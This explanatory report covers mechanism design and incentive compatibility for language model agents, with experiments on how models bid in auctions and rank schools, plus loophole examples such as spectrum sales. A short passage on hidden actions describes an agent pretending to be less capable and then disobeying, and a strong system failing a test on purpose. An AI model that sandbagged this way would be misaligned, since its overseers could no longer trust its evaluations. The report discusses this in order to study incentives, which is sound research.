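# Can language model agents foresee how their own rules will be exploited?

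## What incentive compatibility means, and the four abilities it calls for

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for participants who have their own aims and know things the rules' author does not. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants say or do into an outcome and, in some cases, payments. Auctions, voting procedures and wage contracts are mechanisms. A mechanism is incentive compatible when each participant, given its preferences and information, does best by acting as the rules' author intended.

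Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, traces mechanism design to the long dispute over socialism and capitalism. Economists could use price theory to show that free markets allocate goods efficiently under some conditions, but they could not use it to compare a market with a planned economy on equal terms. Leonid Hurwicz made that comparison possible. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In 1972 he added incentive compatibility to deal with participants who send false messages when they benefit from doing so. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, the theory became widely useful with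 this addition.

The participants can also be language model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running code or negotiating a price, on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Such agents now draft contracts, allocation rules and laws for one another, so it matters whether they can tell in advance how a rule will be exploited. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that these agents have private information almost by construction. A model works from a limited stretch of text, its context window, so a supervisor can't see what a subordinate agent has read but not passed on. It is harder to say whether a program has preferences, but the theory can work with a weak notion of them. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh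 and Morris, 2026) offers one reading in which "preferences" is shorthand for coherent choices.

### Three rules for one block of computing time

Suppose agents A, B and C all want the same block of computing time. It is worth $9 to A, $7 to B and $4 to C, and each agent alone knows its own figure. The machine's operator wants to give the block to the agent that values it most.

The operator might give the block free to whichever agent states the highest need. If all three tell the truth, A gets the block and gains 9. But B could state 10 and gain 7, or C could do the same and gain 4. A would then have to state 11, and the numbers could keep rising without limit because stating a higher one doesn't change what an agent pays. If the operator caps statements at 10, all three state 10 and the operator has to choose by lottery. The block then yields 6.67 on average instead of 9, and the operator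 has learned nothing about who needs it.

Making the winner pay its own bid removes B's incentive to exaggerate, because B would have to pay more than 9 to win a block worth 7 to it. But A now has a reason to underbid. If A bids its true value of 9, it pays 9 and gains nothing, while a bid of 7.01 would still win and gain it 1.99. To underbid safely, A has to guess B's bid. If it guesses wrong and bids 6.50, B wins with a truthful bid of 7, and the block goes to the agent that values it less.

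Now suppose the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bids 9, pays 7 and gains 2. Any other bid above 7 would give A the same result, and a bid below 7 would lose it the block and the gain of 2. B could win only by bidding above 9, and would then pay 9 and lose 2. C would lose 5 the same way. The same reasoning applies to other numbers. If h is the highest bid among the other agents, an agent with value v gets v − h if it wins and 0 if it doesn't, whatever it bid, and a truthful bid wins exactly when v − h is positive.

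| Rule | Result if all are truthful | Most that each could gain by misreporting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highest stated need, free | A gains 9 | A: 0, B: 7, C: 4 |
| Winner pays its own bid | A gains 0, operator receives 9 | A: just under 2, B: 0, C: 0 |
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | A gains 2, operator receives 7 | Nobody gains |

The last column gives each agent's regret: the most it could gain by misreporting instead of telling the truth.

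### The conditions in symbols

Write v for what an agent privately knows (theorists call this its type), r for what it reports, and s for the reports of everybody else. Let u(r, s; v) be the payoff to an agent whose true type is v. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the field, gives the strongest condition in a form equivalent to this:

u(v, s; v) ≥ u(r, s; v) for every v, r and s.

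A mechanism is strategyproof if reporting truthfully leaves each participant at least as well off as any lie would, whatever the others report. Regret is then zero in every possible case. The second-price rule is one example of a strategyproof mechanism.

The weaker, Bayesian form of incentive compatibility only requires truth to be best on average, over what the agent believes about the others and on the assumption that they are truthful:

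E[u(v, s; v)] ≥ E[u(r, s; v)] for every v and r.

A variant of the pay-your-own-bid rule shows how much weaker this is. Suppose each agent believes that its two rivals' values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. Its best bid is then two thirds of its value, provided the others do the same. The operator can build this reduction into the rule, so that the agent with the highest report wins and pays two thirds of what it reported. Reporting truthfully is now best on average, but not in every case. If A truthfully reports 9 and wins, it pays 6 and gains 3. Had it known that the next-highest report was 7, it could have reported 7.01, paid 4.67 and gained 4.33.

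The guarantee also depends on what the bidders believe. If A comes to think that only one rival is bidding, its best report falls to 6.75, and B wins the block by truthfully reporting 7. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, warns designers that a mechanism that is incentive compatible under one set of beliefs may not be under another.

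Designers usually want two more things. A mechanism is individually rational if it leaves each participant at least as well off as if it had stayed out. Counting the payoff from staying out as zero, that is

u(v, s; v) ≥ 0 for every v and s,

or, in the Bayesian version, E[u(v, s; v)] ≥ 0 for every v. Budget balance concerns the payments p₁, …, pₙ that the participants make, with money they receive counted as negative. Exact balance means p₁ + … + pₙ = 0. Weak balance means p₁ + … + pₙ ≥ 0, so that the mechanism never needs money from outside. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026), a design for markets in which software agents trade computing services, adopts the weak form.

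The second-price rule is individually rational and weakly balanced, but A's payment of 7 leaves the group. Returning it in equal shares would give B a reason to overbid. B, who will lose anyway, could raise its bid to 8.90, which would raise the price to match and increase B's share from 2.33 to 2.97. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes the same problem in a wider family of mechanisms for funding public goods, where sharing out the surplus destroys the incentive to tell the truth.

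### Hidden actions

Agents act as well as report. A might win the block by claiming an urgent simulation and then run something else on it. Economists call the problem of hidden information adverse selection and the problem of hidden action moral hazard. In Myerson's terms, a plan has to secure honesty to address adverse selection and obedience to address moral hazard. It is incentive compatible only if being honest and obedient is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by lying or disobeying while the rest comply.

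His worked case is a project that costs investors 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A diligent manager succeeds half the time. A careless one succeeds a quarter of the time but pockets hidden benefits worth 30. Let w be the manager's net pay after a success and c the collateral it forfeits after a failure. Diligence is the better choice for the manager only if

½w − ½c ≥ 30 + ¼w − ¾c,

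which simplifies to w ≥ 120 − c. A manager with nothing to forfeit must therefore receive 120 out of the 240. That leaves investors with 120 half the time, an average of 60 against an outlay of 100, so they will not fund a project that is worth funding. They break even only when the manager can put up 40.

With AI agents the cost of the reward may matter less, since raising a reward signal in training need not cost any money, as Bergemann and colleagues observe. Their difficulty lies elsewhere: the designer knows neither what the agent wants nor what it can do. They also show why it is not enough to check honesty and obedience separately. An agent can make a double deviation, in which it first pretends to be less capable than it is and then disobeys the instruction that the pretence earned it. Stripped to essentials, their condition is

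E[U(a(v); v) + R(v, a(v))] ≥ E[U(b; v) + R(r, b)].

Here a(v) is the action the mechanism recommends after a truthful report, U is the agent's own payoff from an action, and R is the reward for a report and an action together. The inequality must hold for every action b the agent can actually take and every report r it could pass off as true. The limit on reports helps the designer because a weak system cannot pass a test that is beyond it, although a strong one can still fail on purpose.

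### The revelation principle

A designer could try endless procedures, such as sealed bids, deposits or rounds of haggling. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism with the same outcomes, where participants simply report their private information and truth-telling is an equilibrium.

The proof constructs a new mechanism in which each participant reports its type. The operator works out the message that each type would have sent under the old mechanism and applies the old rule to those messages. If a participant could gain by lying about its type, it could also have gained by sending a different message in the old mechanism, which contradicts the assumption that the old behaviour was an equilibrium. The two-thirds rule above came from this construction, with the operator shading bids on the agents' behalf.

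The designer needs to search only truthful direct mechanisms, where the requirements take the form of inequalities like those above. If none of these mechanisms achieves the designer's goal, no other procedure will. In Myerson's example of one buyer and one seller with two possible values each, the problem has only eight variables, and linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the best mechanism.

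Under the revelation principle, truth-telling may be only one of several equilibria. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a simple two-sided auction in which a buyer and a seller each name a price. It has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best result any mechanism could achieve to no benefit at all. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) therefore defines the designer's problem so that a mechanism's value depends on the whole set of its equilibrium outcomes. If a designer checks only the truthful equilibrium, participants may still end up in a different one.

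### Two limits on every designer

Theorists have also proved that some goals are impossible for any mechanism to achieve. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 studied voting rules that don't use chance, let voters rank the alternatives in any order, and allow at least three alternatives to win. Both proved that the only strategyproof rule of this kind is dictatorship, where one voter fixed in advance always gets its favourite.

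Suppose nine agents choose among maintenance schedules X, Y and Z by simple plurality. Four favour X, three favour Y, and two favour Z with Y as their second choice. If everyone votes honestly, X wins. If the two Z supporters vote for Y instead, Y wins by five to four, which they prefer to X. Another voting rule would change the situations in which misreporting helps, but would not eliminate them. The second-price auction escapes the theorem only because each agent there cares about nothing except whether it gets the block and what it pays.

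The other limit concerns trade, and Myerson introduces it with a small example. An object is worth 0 or 80 to its seller and 20 or 100 to a buyer, all equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, has them trade at the midpoint. A seller who values the object at 0 and says so sells at 10 half the time and at 50 half the time, for an average of 30. A seller who falsely claims 80 sells only to a buyer who values the object at 100, at a price of 90, but averages 45 and so has a reason to lie. The best incentive-compatible plan makes the lie unprofitable by blocking some beneficial trades, which happens with probability 1/12.

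Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved the general result. If the two values are independent and spread without gaps over ranges that overlap, no mechanism can be incentive compatible (even in the Bayesian sense), individually rational, and efficient without an outside subsidy. Efficient here means that trade happens exactly when the buyer values the object more. With both values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the subsidy must average at least 1/6, equal to the entire expected gain from efficient trade. Without a subsidy, the best feasible mechanism allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which captures about 84% of the possible gain.

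The impossibility depends on the theorem's conditions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, with equal chances, a fixed price of 2 is self-financing, voluntary, truthful and fully efficient, as Myerson and Satterthwaite show. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that the impossibility also depends on how money enters payoffs, and that efficient trade becomes possible when, for instance, the traders are sufficiently averse to risk. Where the conditions hold, the theorem applies to human and machine designers alike. If a language model proposes a trading rule that supposedly has all four properties in such a setting, a reader can know there is a mistake before finding it. Ghoroghi suggests using the theorem to decide which property to relax and how much to sacrifice by relaxing it.

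### What a proof of safety takes for granted

A proof that a rule is incentive compatible always assumes a particular list of preferences, actions and information. If the world contains something missing from that list, the rule can fail even though the proof is correct.

Actions are the easiest thing to leave out. In the second-price auction, A could offer B 1 to bid nothing. The price would then fall from 7 to C's bid of 4, so after the payment A would gain 4 instead of 2, and B would gain 1 instead of 0. This is a side payment, a transfer between participants that depends on what they do and creates no new value. The proof that the auction is strategyproof covers only one agent misreporting on its own. It does not cover this kind of deal, or a dishonest operator who reads the bids, invents one of 8.90 and charges A that amount.

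Information can leak in the same way. Myerson's best trading plan gives traders a reason to be honest only while each reports to the mediator in private. If a seller with value 0 learns that the buyer has already reported a value of 100, the seller earns 50 by being honest but about 67 on average by claiming 80. Agents that posted their reports to a shared log would break the plan without meaning to. Agents may also have preferences about what others pay. If C's principal competes with A's, C may want A to pay more. It can then bid 8.90 for a block it does not expect to win and make A pay 8.90 at no expense to itself.

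Bergemann and colleagues partly address this by treating the agent's preferences and capabilities as unknown. But their designer starts from a known, finite set of actions and is unsure only which of these the agent can take. Their approach doesn't cover an action that nobody thought to include in the set.

### Four abilities that come apart

Foreseeing how a rule will be exploited and preventing it draws on four abilities: acting well under a given rule, finding the exploit in a rule, designing a rule that has no exploit, and agreeing on such a rule when the writers must follow it themselves.

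An agent acts well if it picks the report or action that is best for itself. An agent that always bids its true value plays a second-price auction perfectly, even if it understands nothing about the auction. Under the pay-your-own-bid rule, the same habit earns it nothing. Truthful bidding under a single rule is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands incentives, and experiments that vary the rule provide better evidence.

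To find an exploit, an agent must consider each participant's aims in turn and produce a move that benefits that participant. The move may be a misreport or a loophole, which is a way to follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. A may be expert at shading its own bid yet never consider what C could do. *STEER* (2024), a test of economic reasoning in language models, includes an item that comes close to this ability. The model has to judge whether an auction is strategyproof if the second-highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. It is not, because with values of 9, 7 and 4, A can lower its bid to 6, come second and gain 3. However, a model can answer correctly without naming that bid, and the item supplies the rule, so a correct answer shows only that the model can recognize a flawed rule, not that it can design a sound one.

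Designing a strategyproof rule is harder than finding an exploit, because one profitable lie is enough to show that a rule fails, while a strategyproof rule must make every lie unprofitable in every situation. With three agents and ten possible values each, that means satisfying 27,000 inequalities. A patch, an amendment meant to close a loophole, can also open another, just as charging the winner its own bid replaced exaggeration with underbidding. Bergemann and colleagues find a similar gap in computation. In the finite version of their model, a computer can decide in polynomial time, meaning time that grows manageably with the size of the problem, whether some scheme of rewards supports a given policy, but they have no such general method for finding the best policy. Success at design also doesn't guarantee skill at finding exploits, since a model can produce the second-price auction from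 memory and still miss the loophole in an unfamiliar rule.

The preferred rule changes if A, B and C, knowing their own values, choose the one they will live under. The second-price auction would leave A with 2 and the others with nothing, because the 7 that A pays goes to the operator. A free lottery that ignores all reports is also strategyproof, and it is worth 3 to A, 2.33 to B and 1.33 to C on average. All three prefer the lottery, even though the auction always puts the block to its best use.

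A skilled designer could offer them something better by keeping the auction and paying each agent a third of the lower of the other two agents' bids. No agent's own bid affects its rebate, so bidding truthfully is still the best strategy, and the group gets back 5 of the 7 paid. A now ends with 3.33 and C with 2.33, both better than under the lottery. B gets 1.33, which is worse, so B votes against the design. If ratification, the vote or signature that puts a proposed rule into force, must be unanimous, B's vote blocks it.

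When agents negotiate over which rule to adopt, arguing openly for one may reveal the private information that the rule was supposed to elicit, because an agent's preference depends on what it privately knows. In Myerson's trading example, a seller who values the good at 80 expects to gain nothing from the plan that makes trade most likely and 5 from an alternative. A seller who values it at 0 expects to gain 33.33 from the first plan and 25 from the alternative.

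## Do models act truthfully when truth is the best strategy?

Acting well under a given rule is the easiest of the four abilities to measure when the rule is strategyproof, because an experimenter can then score a bid without guessing what the bidder expected its rivals to do. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in this way. They wanted models that could follow the instructions but still made enough mistakes to study. All four are far weaker than the best models of December 2026.

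In each auction, three bidders competed for one item, each with a private value between $0 and $49. The sealed-bid format used the second-price rule. In the ascending-clock format, the price rose from zero in steps of 50 cents, and at every step each bidder chose whether to stay in or leave for good, without learning who else had left. The last bidder won and paid the price at which the runner-up had left. In both formats, a bidder's best strategy is to go as high as their own value and no higher.

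| Model | Mean deviation from value, sealed bids | Mean deviation from value, ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid below their values on average in the sealed format and came closer to their values in the clock format. Claude's average understates its errors because its overbids partly cancelled its underbids. Ignoring the sign, its sealed bids were off by about $2. Some of the models' sealed bids were off by $10 to $20.

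Most of these errors would have cost the bidder little. Suppose a bidder with a value of $33 bids $3.30 too low while its two rivals bid truthfully. It misses out only if the higher rival bid falls in that gap, which costs it about 14 cents on average, out of an expected gain of about $5. A bid $15 too low costs it a little over $2 on average. The deviations are therefore a better measure of how well a model has recognised the best strategy than of how much money it would lose.

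### Why the clock makes the safe choice easier to see

The economist Shengwu Li gave one explanation in 2017, when he defined obvious strategyproofness. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, whenever a participant could abandon the truthful strategy, the best possible result of doing so is no better than the worst possible result of staying truthful.

The sealed second-price auction fails this test. In the earlier example, the block of computing time is worth 9 to agent A. If A bids 9, it might lose and gain nothing, while if it bids 8, it might win at a price of 0 and gain 9. Lying therefore looks better when A compares the worst result of bidding truthfully with the best result of lying. To see that 9 is the better bid, A has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

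With a clock, A can skip that exercise because it never needs to think about B or C. When the price is 5, leaving gives A 0, while staying with a plan to leave at 9 gives it at least 0. Once the price has passed 9, leaving still gives 0, and staying gives either 0 or a loss.

Zhu and colleagues do not credit obviousness with the whole improvement, because the clock also replaces one difficult number with a series of yes-or-no choices. They tried to separate the two effects by keeping the sealed format and adding a short text that laid out the possible outcomes and explained that a bid decides who wins but not what the winner pays. This text produced a good part of the clock's benefit. Averaged over the four models, the mean deviation shrank from −$2.67 to −$1.13, compared with about −$0.50 with the clock.

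Bidders may have an easier way to find the truthful bid within the sealed format. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) considers a bidder who compares each bid only with the next one up. Let v be the bidder's value, b its bid and p the highest rival bid, all in whole units. Raising the bid from b to b + 1 changes the bidder's payoff by v − b if p = b, and otherwise changes nothing. For A, whose value is 9, going from 6 to 7 matters only if the highest rival bid is 6, in which case A wins the block for 6 and gains 3. Every step up to 9 can only help, the step from 9 to 10 makes no difference, and every step after that can only hurt. A bidder who follows these comparisons ends at its value or one unit above it. This suggests prompting a model to compare bids one step at a time, which Zhu and colleagues did not try.

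### Model bidders and human bidders

People also bid more truthfully with a clock. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, a paper last revised in September 2026, compared five models with people across seven auction formats. They measured the average distance between a bid and the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid:

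100 × E|b − b*| / E[b*].

In a second-price or clock auction, b* is the bidder's own value. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, b* is the equilibrium bid. With private values, this is two thirds of the bidder's value, as in the earlier example.

| Bidders | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
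|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | 47.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 60.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 32.3 |

The human figures were reconstructed from statistics in published experiments, so small differences between people and models mean little. The ranking of auction formats is more reliable. People, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all did worse under the first-price rule, where the right bid depends on what others will do, than under the second-price rule, where it doesn't. Wherever there were enough clock bids to judge, these three models also bid better in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones.

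The models' errors also differed from people's. In one of the source experiments, people in second-price auctions bid above their value 67% of the time and below it only 6% of the time. But 81% of GPT-4o's wrong bids were too low, as were all of Gemini's. Only Claude usually bid too high when it erred, as people do. This makes it hard to explain the models' mistakes as imitation of human bidders in the training data.

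### School places, and advice that helps or harms

Deferred acceptance is a standard procedure for assigning students to schools. Each student submits a ranking and applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects those it has no room for. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school drops an applicant it was keeping if one with higher priority arrives. When there are no more rejections, the places become final.

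Under deferred acceptance, no placement is final until the end, so a student risks nothing by ranking a popular school first. If that school rejects them, they have the same chance at their second choice as if they had applied there first. Under the older Boston mechanism, schools fill their places permanently in each round, so a student rejected by their first choice may find the second already full. Truthful ranking is the best strategy under deferred acceptance, although *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) notes that this requires students to be able to rank every school at no cost.

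People often fail to see when truth is the best strategy. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found that parents frequently misreported their preferences. They did so at similar rates under deferred acceptance, where truth is the best strategy, and under two procedures that reward some lies. Participants with higher cognitive ability misreported more often.

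Zhu and colleagues had four models play students, with four students competing for four places. Each prompt listed the student's true preferences, its priorities and a ranking of the schools by popularity, which a truthful student would ignore. The models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order on average, ranging from 1% for GPT-4o to 8% for Gemini. Each ranking contains six pairs, so the average is about one misplaced pair in every four rankings. When the researchers added a short explanation that began "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate", the error fell to 0.2%.

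They also tested an obviously strategyproof version of the procedure, which exists only for certain priority orders. One student at a time says whether a particular school is their favourite among those left, and a yes secures the place immediately. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors in these decisions, Gemma made 3 in 210, and Claude made 16 in 194. In 13 of those 16 cases, Claude turned down the school that its prompt listed as its favourite. These are error rates for single decisions, so they aren't comparable with the 4.2% for full rankings.

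Asking the models to think harder about the procedure or about their rivals often made them worse:

| Prompt added | Ranking error, school places (4.2% without it) | Mean bid deviation, sealed auction (−$2.67 without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Think one rejection ahead | 7.8% | not tested |
| Think two rejections ahead | 5.1% | not tested |
| What will the others do? | 5.1% | −$3.04 |
| What do the others expect you to do? | 9.1% | −$3.47 |

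Gemma was affected most, with its ranking error rising from 2.6% to 14.3% under the last of these prompts. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such prompts lead a model to strategise without helping it reach a conclusion. The questions would be irrelevant to a model that understood why telling the truth is safe. The same explanation would fit the finding about cognitive ability among parents and students, since people must be able to devise a scheme before it can mislead them.

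### Better bids without better reasons

The models wrote a short plan before each bid. Zhu and colleagues collected 21,990 of these plans and searched them for phrases showing, for example, that the model understood the payment rule. They could then check whether a prompt that improved the bids also improved the reasoning in the plans.

Changes in the models' bids did not match changes in their written plans. One prompt included the sentence "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay", which is the main reason to bid truthfully. The average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans written under this prompt repeated the point, and the share that correctly stated the payment rule went from 3.9% to 2.8%. The prompt that laid out the possible outcomes cut the error to $1.29, but what the plans said about the rule again barely changed. A third prompt asked for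 the worst case of each bid. The share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, while the bids hardly changed.

The improvements in bidding are statistically significant when tested as the study's main comparisons, but they fall just short of significance after a correction for all twenty prompts and in a stricter check that treats each of the four models as one unit.

It would be wrong to dismiss the plans as chatter, because they predicted the bids closely. Where a plan named a dollar figure, the correlation with the actual bid was between 0.97 and 0.99. What was missing was a reason suited to the rule. A typical GPT-4o plan, for a value of $34, began "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win", which makes sense when the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o wrote much the same under every payment rule, including a third-price rule, where the winner pays the third-highest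 bid:

| Payment rule | Plans that aim to bid below value | Average bid as a share of value | Equilibrium bid as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 66% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Second-price | 68% | 0.88 | 1 |
| Third-price | 60% | 0.88 | 2 |

The last column shows the correct bids, calculated with the standard formulas for three bidders, which Shah and colleagues give. The correct bid triples from the first row to the last, while GPT-4o's bid barely changes. Someone who saw only its first-price bids might conclude that it knew to bid below its value.

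A bidder can do well after being told in its prompt that bidding truthfully is safe when the winner pays the highest rival bid, but an agent that explains or writes the rules has to know this itself. Otherwise, it has no grounds for preferring a second-price rule to a first-price one. An agent with GPT-4o's habits would advise bidders to bid below their true values under both rules.

The evidence for this worry is indirect. Zhu and colleagues limited plans to 50 words, so a model may have left out something it would explain correctly if asked. Their keyword search could also have missed paraphrases. However, when they had another model check a sample of 2,573 plans for any explanation of why truthful bidding is safe, it found one in only 2.7% of the plans by these four models.

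### Stronger models

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues repeated the auctions with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description of the second-price rule, the average error was 3 cents, which left the helpful prompts nothing to improve. The plans had also changed, with 45% of them including a reason why truthful bidding is safe. Of GPT-5's plans, 55% were mainly a formal argument that no other bid can do better. Good bids and good reasons did tend to appear together in these models. Whenever GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini gave this formal argument, its bid was exactly right.

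GPT-5-mini was also nearly perfect in the first-price auctions that Shah and colleagues ran with private values. It did much worse when the item had the same value for every bidder and each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of it. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high, so a bidder who ignores this overpays, which economists call the winner's curse. In these auctions, GPT-5-mini's bids were off by 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules. These errors were smaller than people's but much larger than its errors of under 1.4% in sealed-bid auctions with private values.

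Much smaller models can now do the arithmetic of a single bid. Khaleti, Tavakoli and Hoseini (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave six open reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid and asked them to choose one. When the models could finish reasoning within 4,096 tokens (word fragments), five of them achieved 91 to 100% of an exact calculator's advantage over a model that does no reasoning. Scores depended heavily on how the answer was collected. On data from eBay auctions, the weakest model rose from 42% to 84% when the experimenters let its reasoning section close before asking for a bid. A low score may therefore reflect the test procedure. GPT-5-mini produced no usable clock bids for Shah and colleagues because it stated the best strategy outright and never worked through the individual steps.

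### Does playing well show an understanding of incentives?

The evidence that models act truthfully when truth is the best strategy comes from the reasoning models. GPT-5-mini bid two thirds of its value under one payment rule and its full value under the other, so a fixed habit cannot explain its bids. GPT-5 bids correctly and often gives a valid proof with its bid. Most examiners would accept that a person who did both understood the auction.

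A model could recognise the auction and recall the solution, including the proof, without understanding it. William Vickrey published the argument for truthful bidding in 1961, and first- and second-price auctions with evenly spread private values are standard textbook examples. To tell recall from understanding, researchers have to change the wording or the rule.

Zhu and colleagues reworded the same second-price auction in terms of a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by anyone else. A bidder who exceeds that price wins and pays it. This description arguably makes the incentive clearer, since a bidder can see that its own bid doesn't affect the price. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfectly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70. In most of its mistaken plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction but applied it to this second-price one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's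 average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

Older models made similar substitutions in other parts of economics. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on supply and demand in settings where no buyer or seller is large enough to influence the price. It therefore doesn't cover strategic behaviour, which was the subject of its predecessor, *STEER*. When asked to find the cheapest way for a consumer to reach a given level of satisfaction, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a more familiar problem in about half of their wrong answers: how to get the most satisfaction from a given budget. On questions about maximising profit, the models often tried each of the multiple-choice answers instead of deriving one, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 33% to 27% when it had to reason before seeing the options. Trying out options is a reasonable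 way to choose a bid, but it is less useful for writing rules, because a rule-writer has no list of candidates to choose from.

GPT-5's success with the reworded auction rules out the simplest form of recall, in which the phrase "second-highest bid" triggers the answer. GPT-5 may still have recognized a famous auction in new words. A stronger test would use a rule with a different solution, but neither auction study reports how GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 5 bids under a third-price rule.

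Matching procedures offer a partial substitute, because some of them reward lies. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in small markets where every agent knew everyone's preferences. Both models were truthful far more often than people under deferred acceptance. They were also more truthful than people under a modified version that gives applicants better matches but can reward a lie. In three of the five sets of preferences, no lie could have helped under that version either, so honesty was often the right choice. But a model that understood the incentives should be at least as truthful when truth is guaranteed to be best. This was not always the case under top trading cycles, a strategyproof procedure in which applicants in effect swap their priorities. Truthful reports would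 have made every outcome under that procedure efficient, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. In some of the markets that the prompt described as job markets, fewer than half of the outcomes were efficient.

Textbook knowledge helps less when the environment is new and its workings are hidden. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) randomly generated purchasing, scheduling and pricing problems and gave each model 100 rounds to learn what worked. Among eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025, scores at the hardest level rose with release date by an average of 41 percentage points a year in purchasing, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 99.6 out of 100 on the hardest purchasing problems. This is good evidence that recent models can work out what an unfamiliar environment rewards.

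It is weaker evidence about incentives, because nobody in these environments has a reason to lie. In the scheduling task, the model assigns workers to tasks, and after each attempt it receives a truthful report of a few pairs who would both prefer to be matched with each other. The models also learned from repeated feedback, whereas a rule-writer has to predict how participants will respond before the rule takes effect.

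## Finding the exploit in a rule

A loophole differs from a violation because it complies with the wording of the rule. Suppose the operator in the earlier example reserves the block of computing time for urgent jobs, defined as those due within 24 hours. Agent A has a project due in a month. If A reports a false deadline, it breaks the rule. But A's principal could exploit a loophole by splitting the project into thirty pieces and making one due each day. Every deadline would be genuine, and A would take the block every day from the agents the operator wanted to help. An inspector could catch the false deadline but would find nothing wrong with the thirty genuine ones, so the operator would have to change the rule.

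An ambiguity is wording with more than one reasonable reading. For example, "within 24 hours" might mean 24 hours from the request or from the start of the job. An ambiguity becomes a loophole only if one reading defeats the rule's purpose and someone gains by choosing it. A's thirty deadlines don't rely on an ambiguity, because they satisfy the rule on either reading.

A rule can also miss its author's goal when nobody exploits it, because the author may dislike the result even if everyone behaves as expected. New Zealand sold radio spectrum under such a rule in 1990, whereas Australia left bidders a loophole in 1993.

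### Two auctions that disappointed their governments

New Zealand sold spectrum rights in sealed-bid, second-price auctions with no minimum price. *Auction Design for the Real World* (McAfee) gives two of the results, taken from *Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan, 1994). One winner bid NZ$100,000 and paid the second-highest bid, NZ$6. Another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000.

These winners did not need a trick, since truthful bidding is already the best strategy for a single licence under this rule. The government's problem was that the public saw it selling licences for far less than they were worth. A reserve price, below which the seller keeps the item, would have helped without giving anyone a reason to bid dishonestly. The winner would pay the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever was higher, and could not change either one by altering its own bid.

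However, Crandall (1998) finds in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy* that the country's second-price sales of cellular rights fetched prices very similar to those in later US auctions, after adjusting for demographic differences. McAfee recommends a reserve price where the seller expects little competition.

Selling several similar licences at once caused another problem, because the argument for truthful bidding only covers an item sold on its own. A bidder that wants only one of seven similar licences has to guess where its rivals will bid. In one sale of seven whose bids McAfee lists, the Totalisator Agency Board bid NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and won only one, for which it paid NZ$100,000. Sky Network TV won four and paid NZ$401,000 for each. The one licence the board had not bid on went for NZ$200,000 to a company that had bid NZ$255,124. In 1996 New Zealand held its first auction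 in which all the lots stayed open at the same time, so that bidders could see how they were doing on each, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*.

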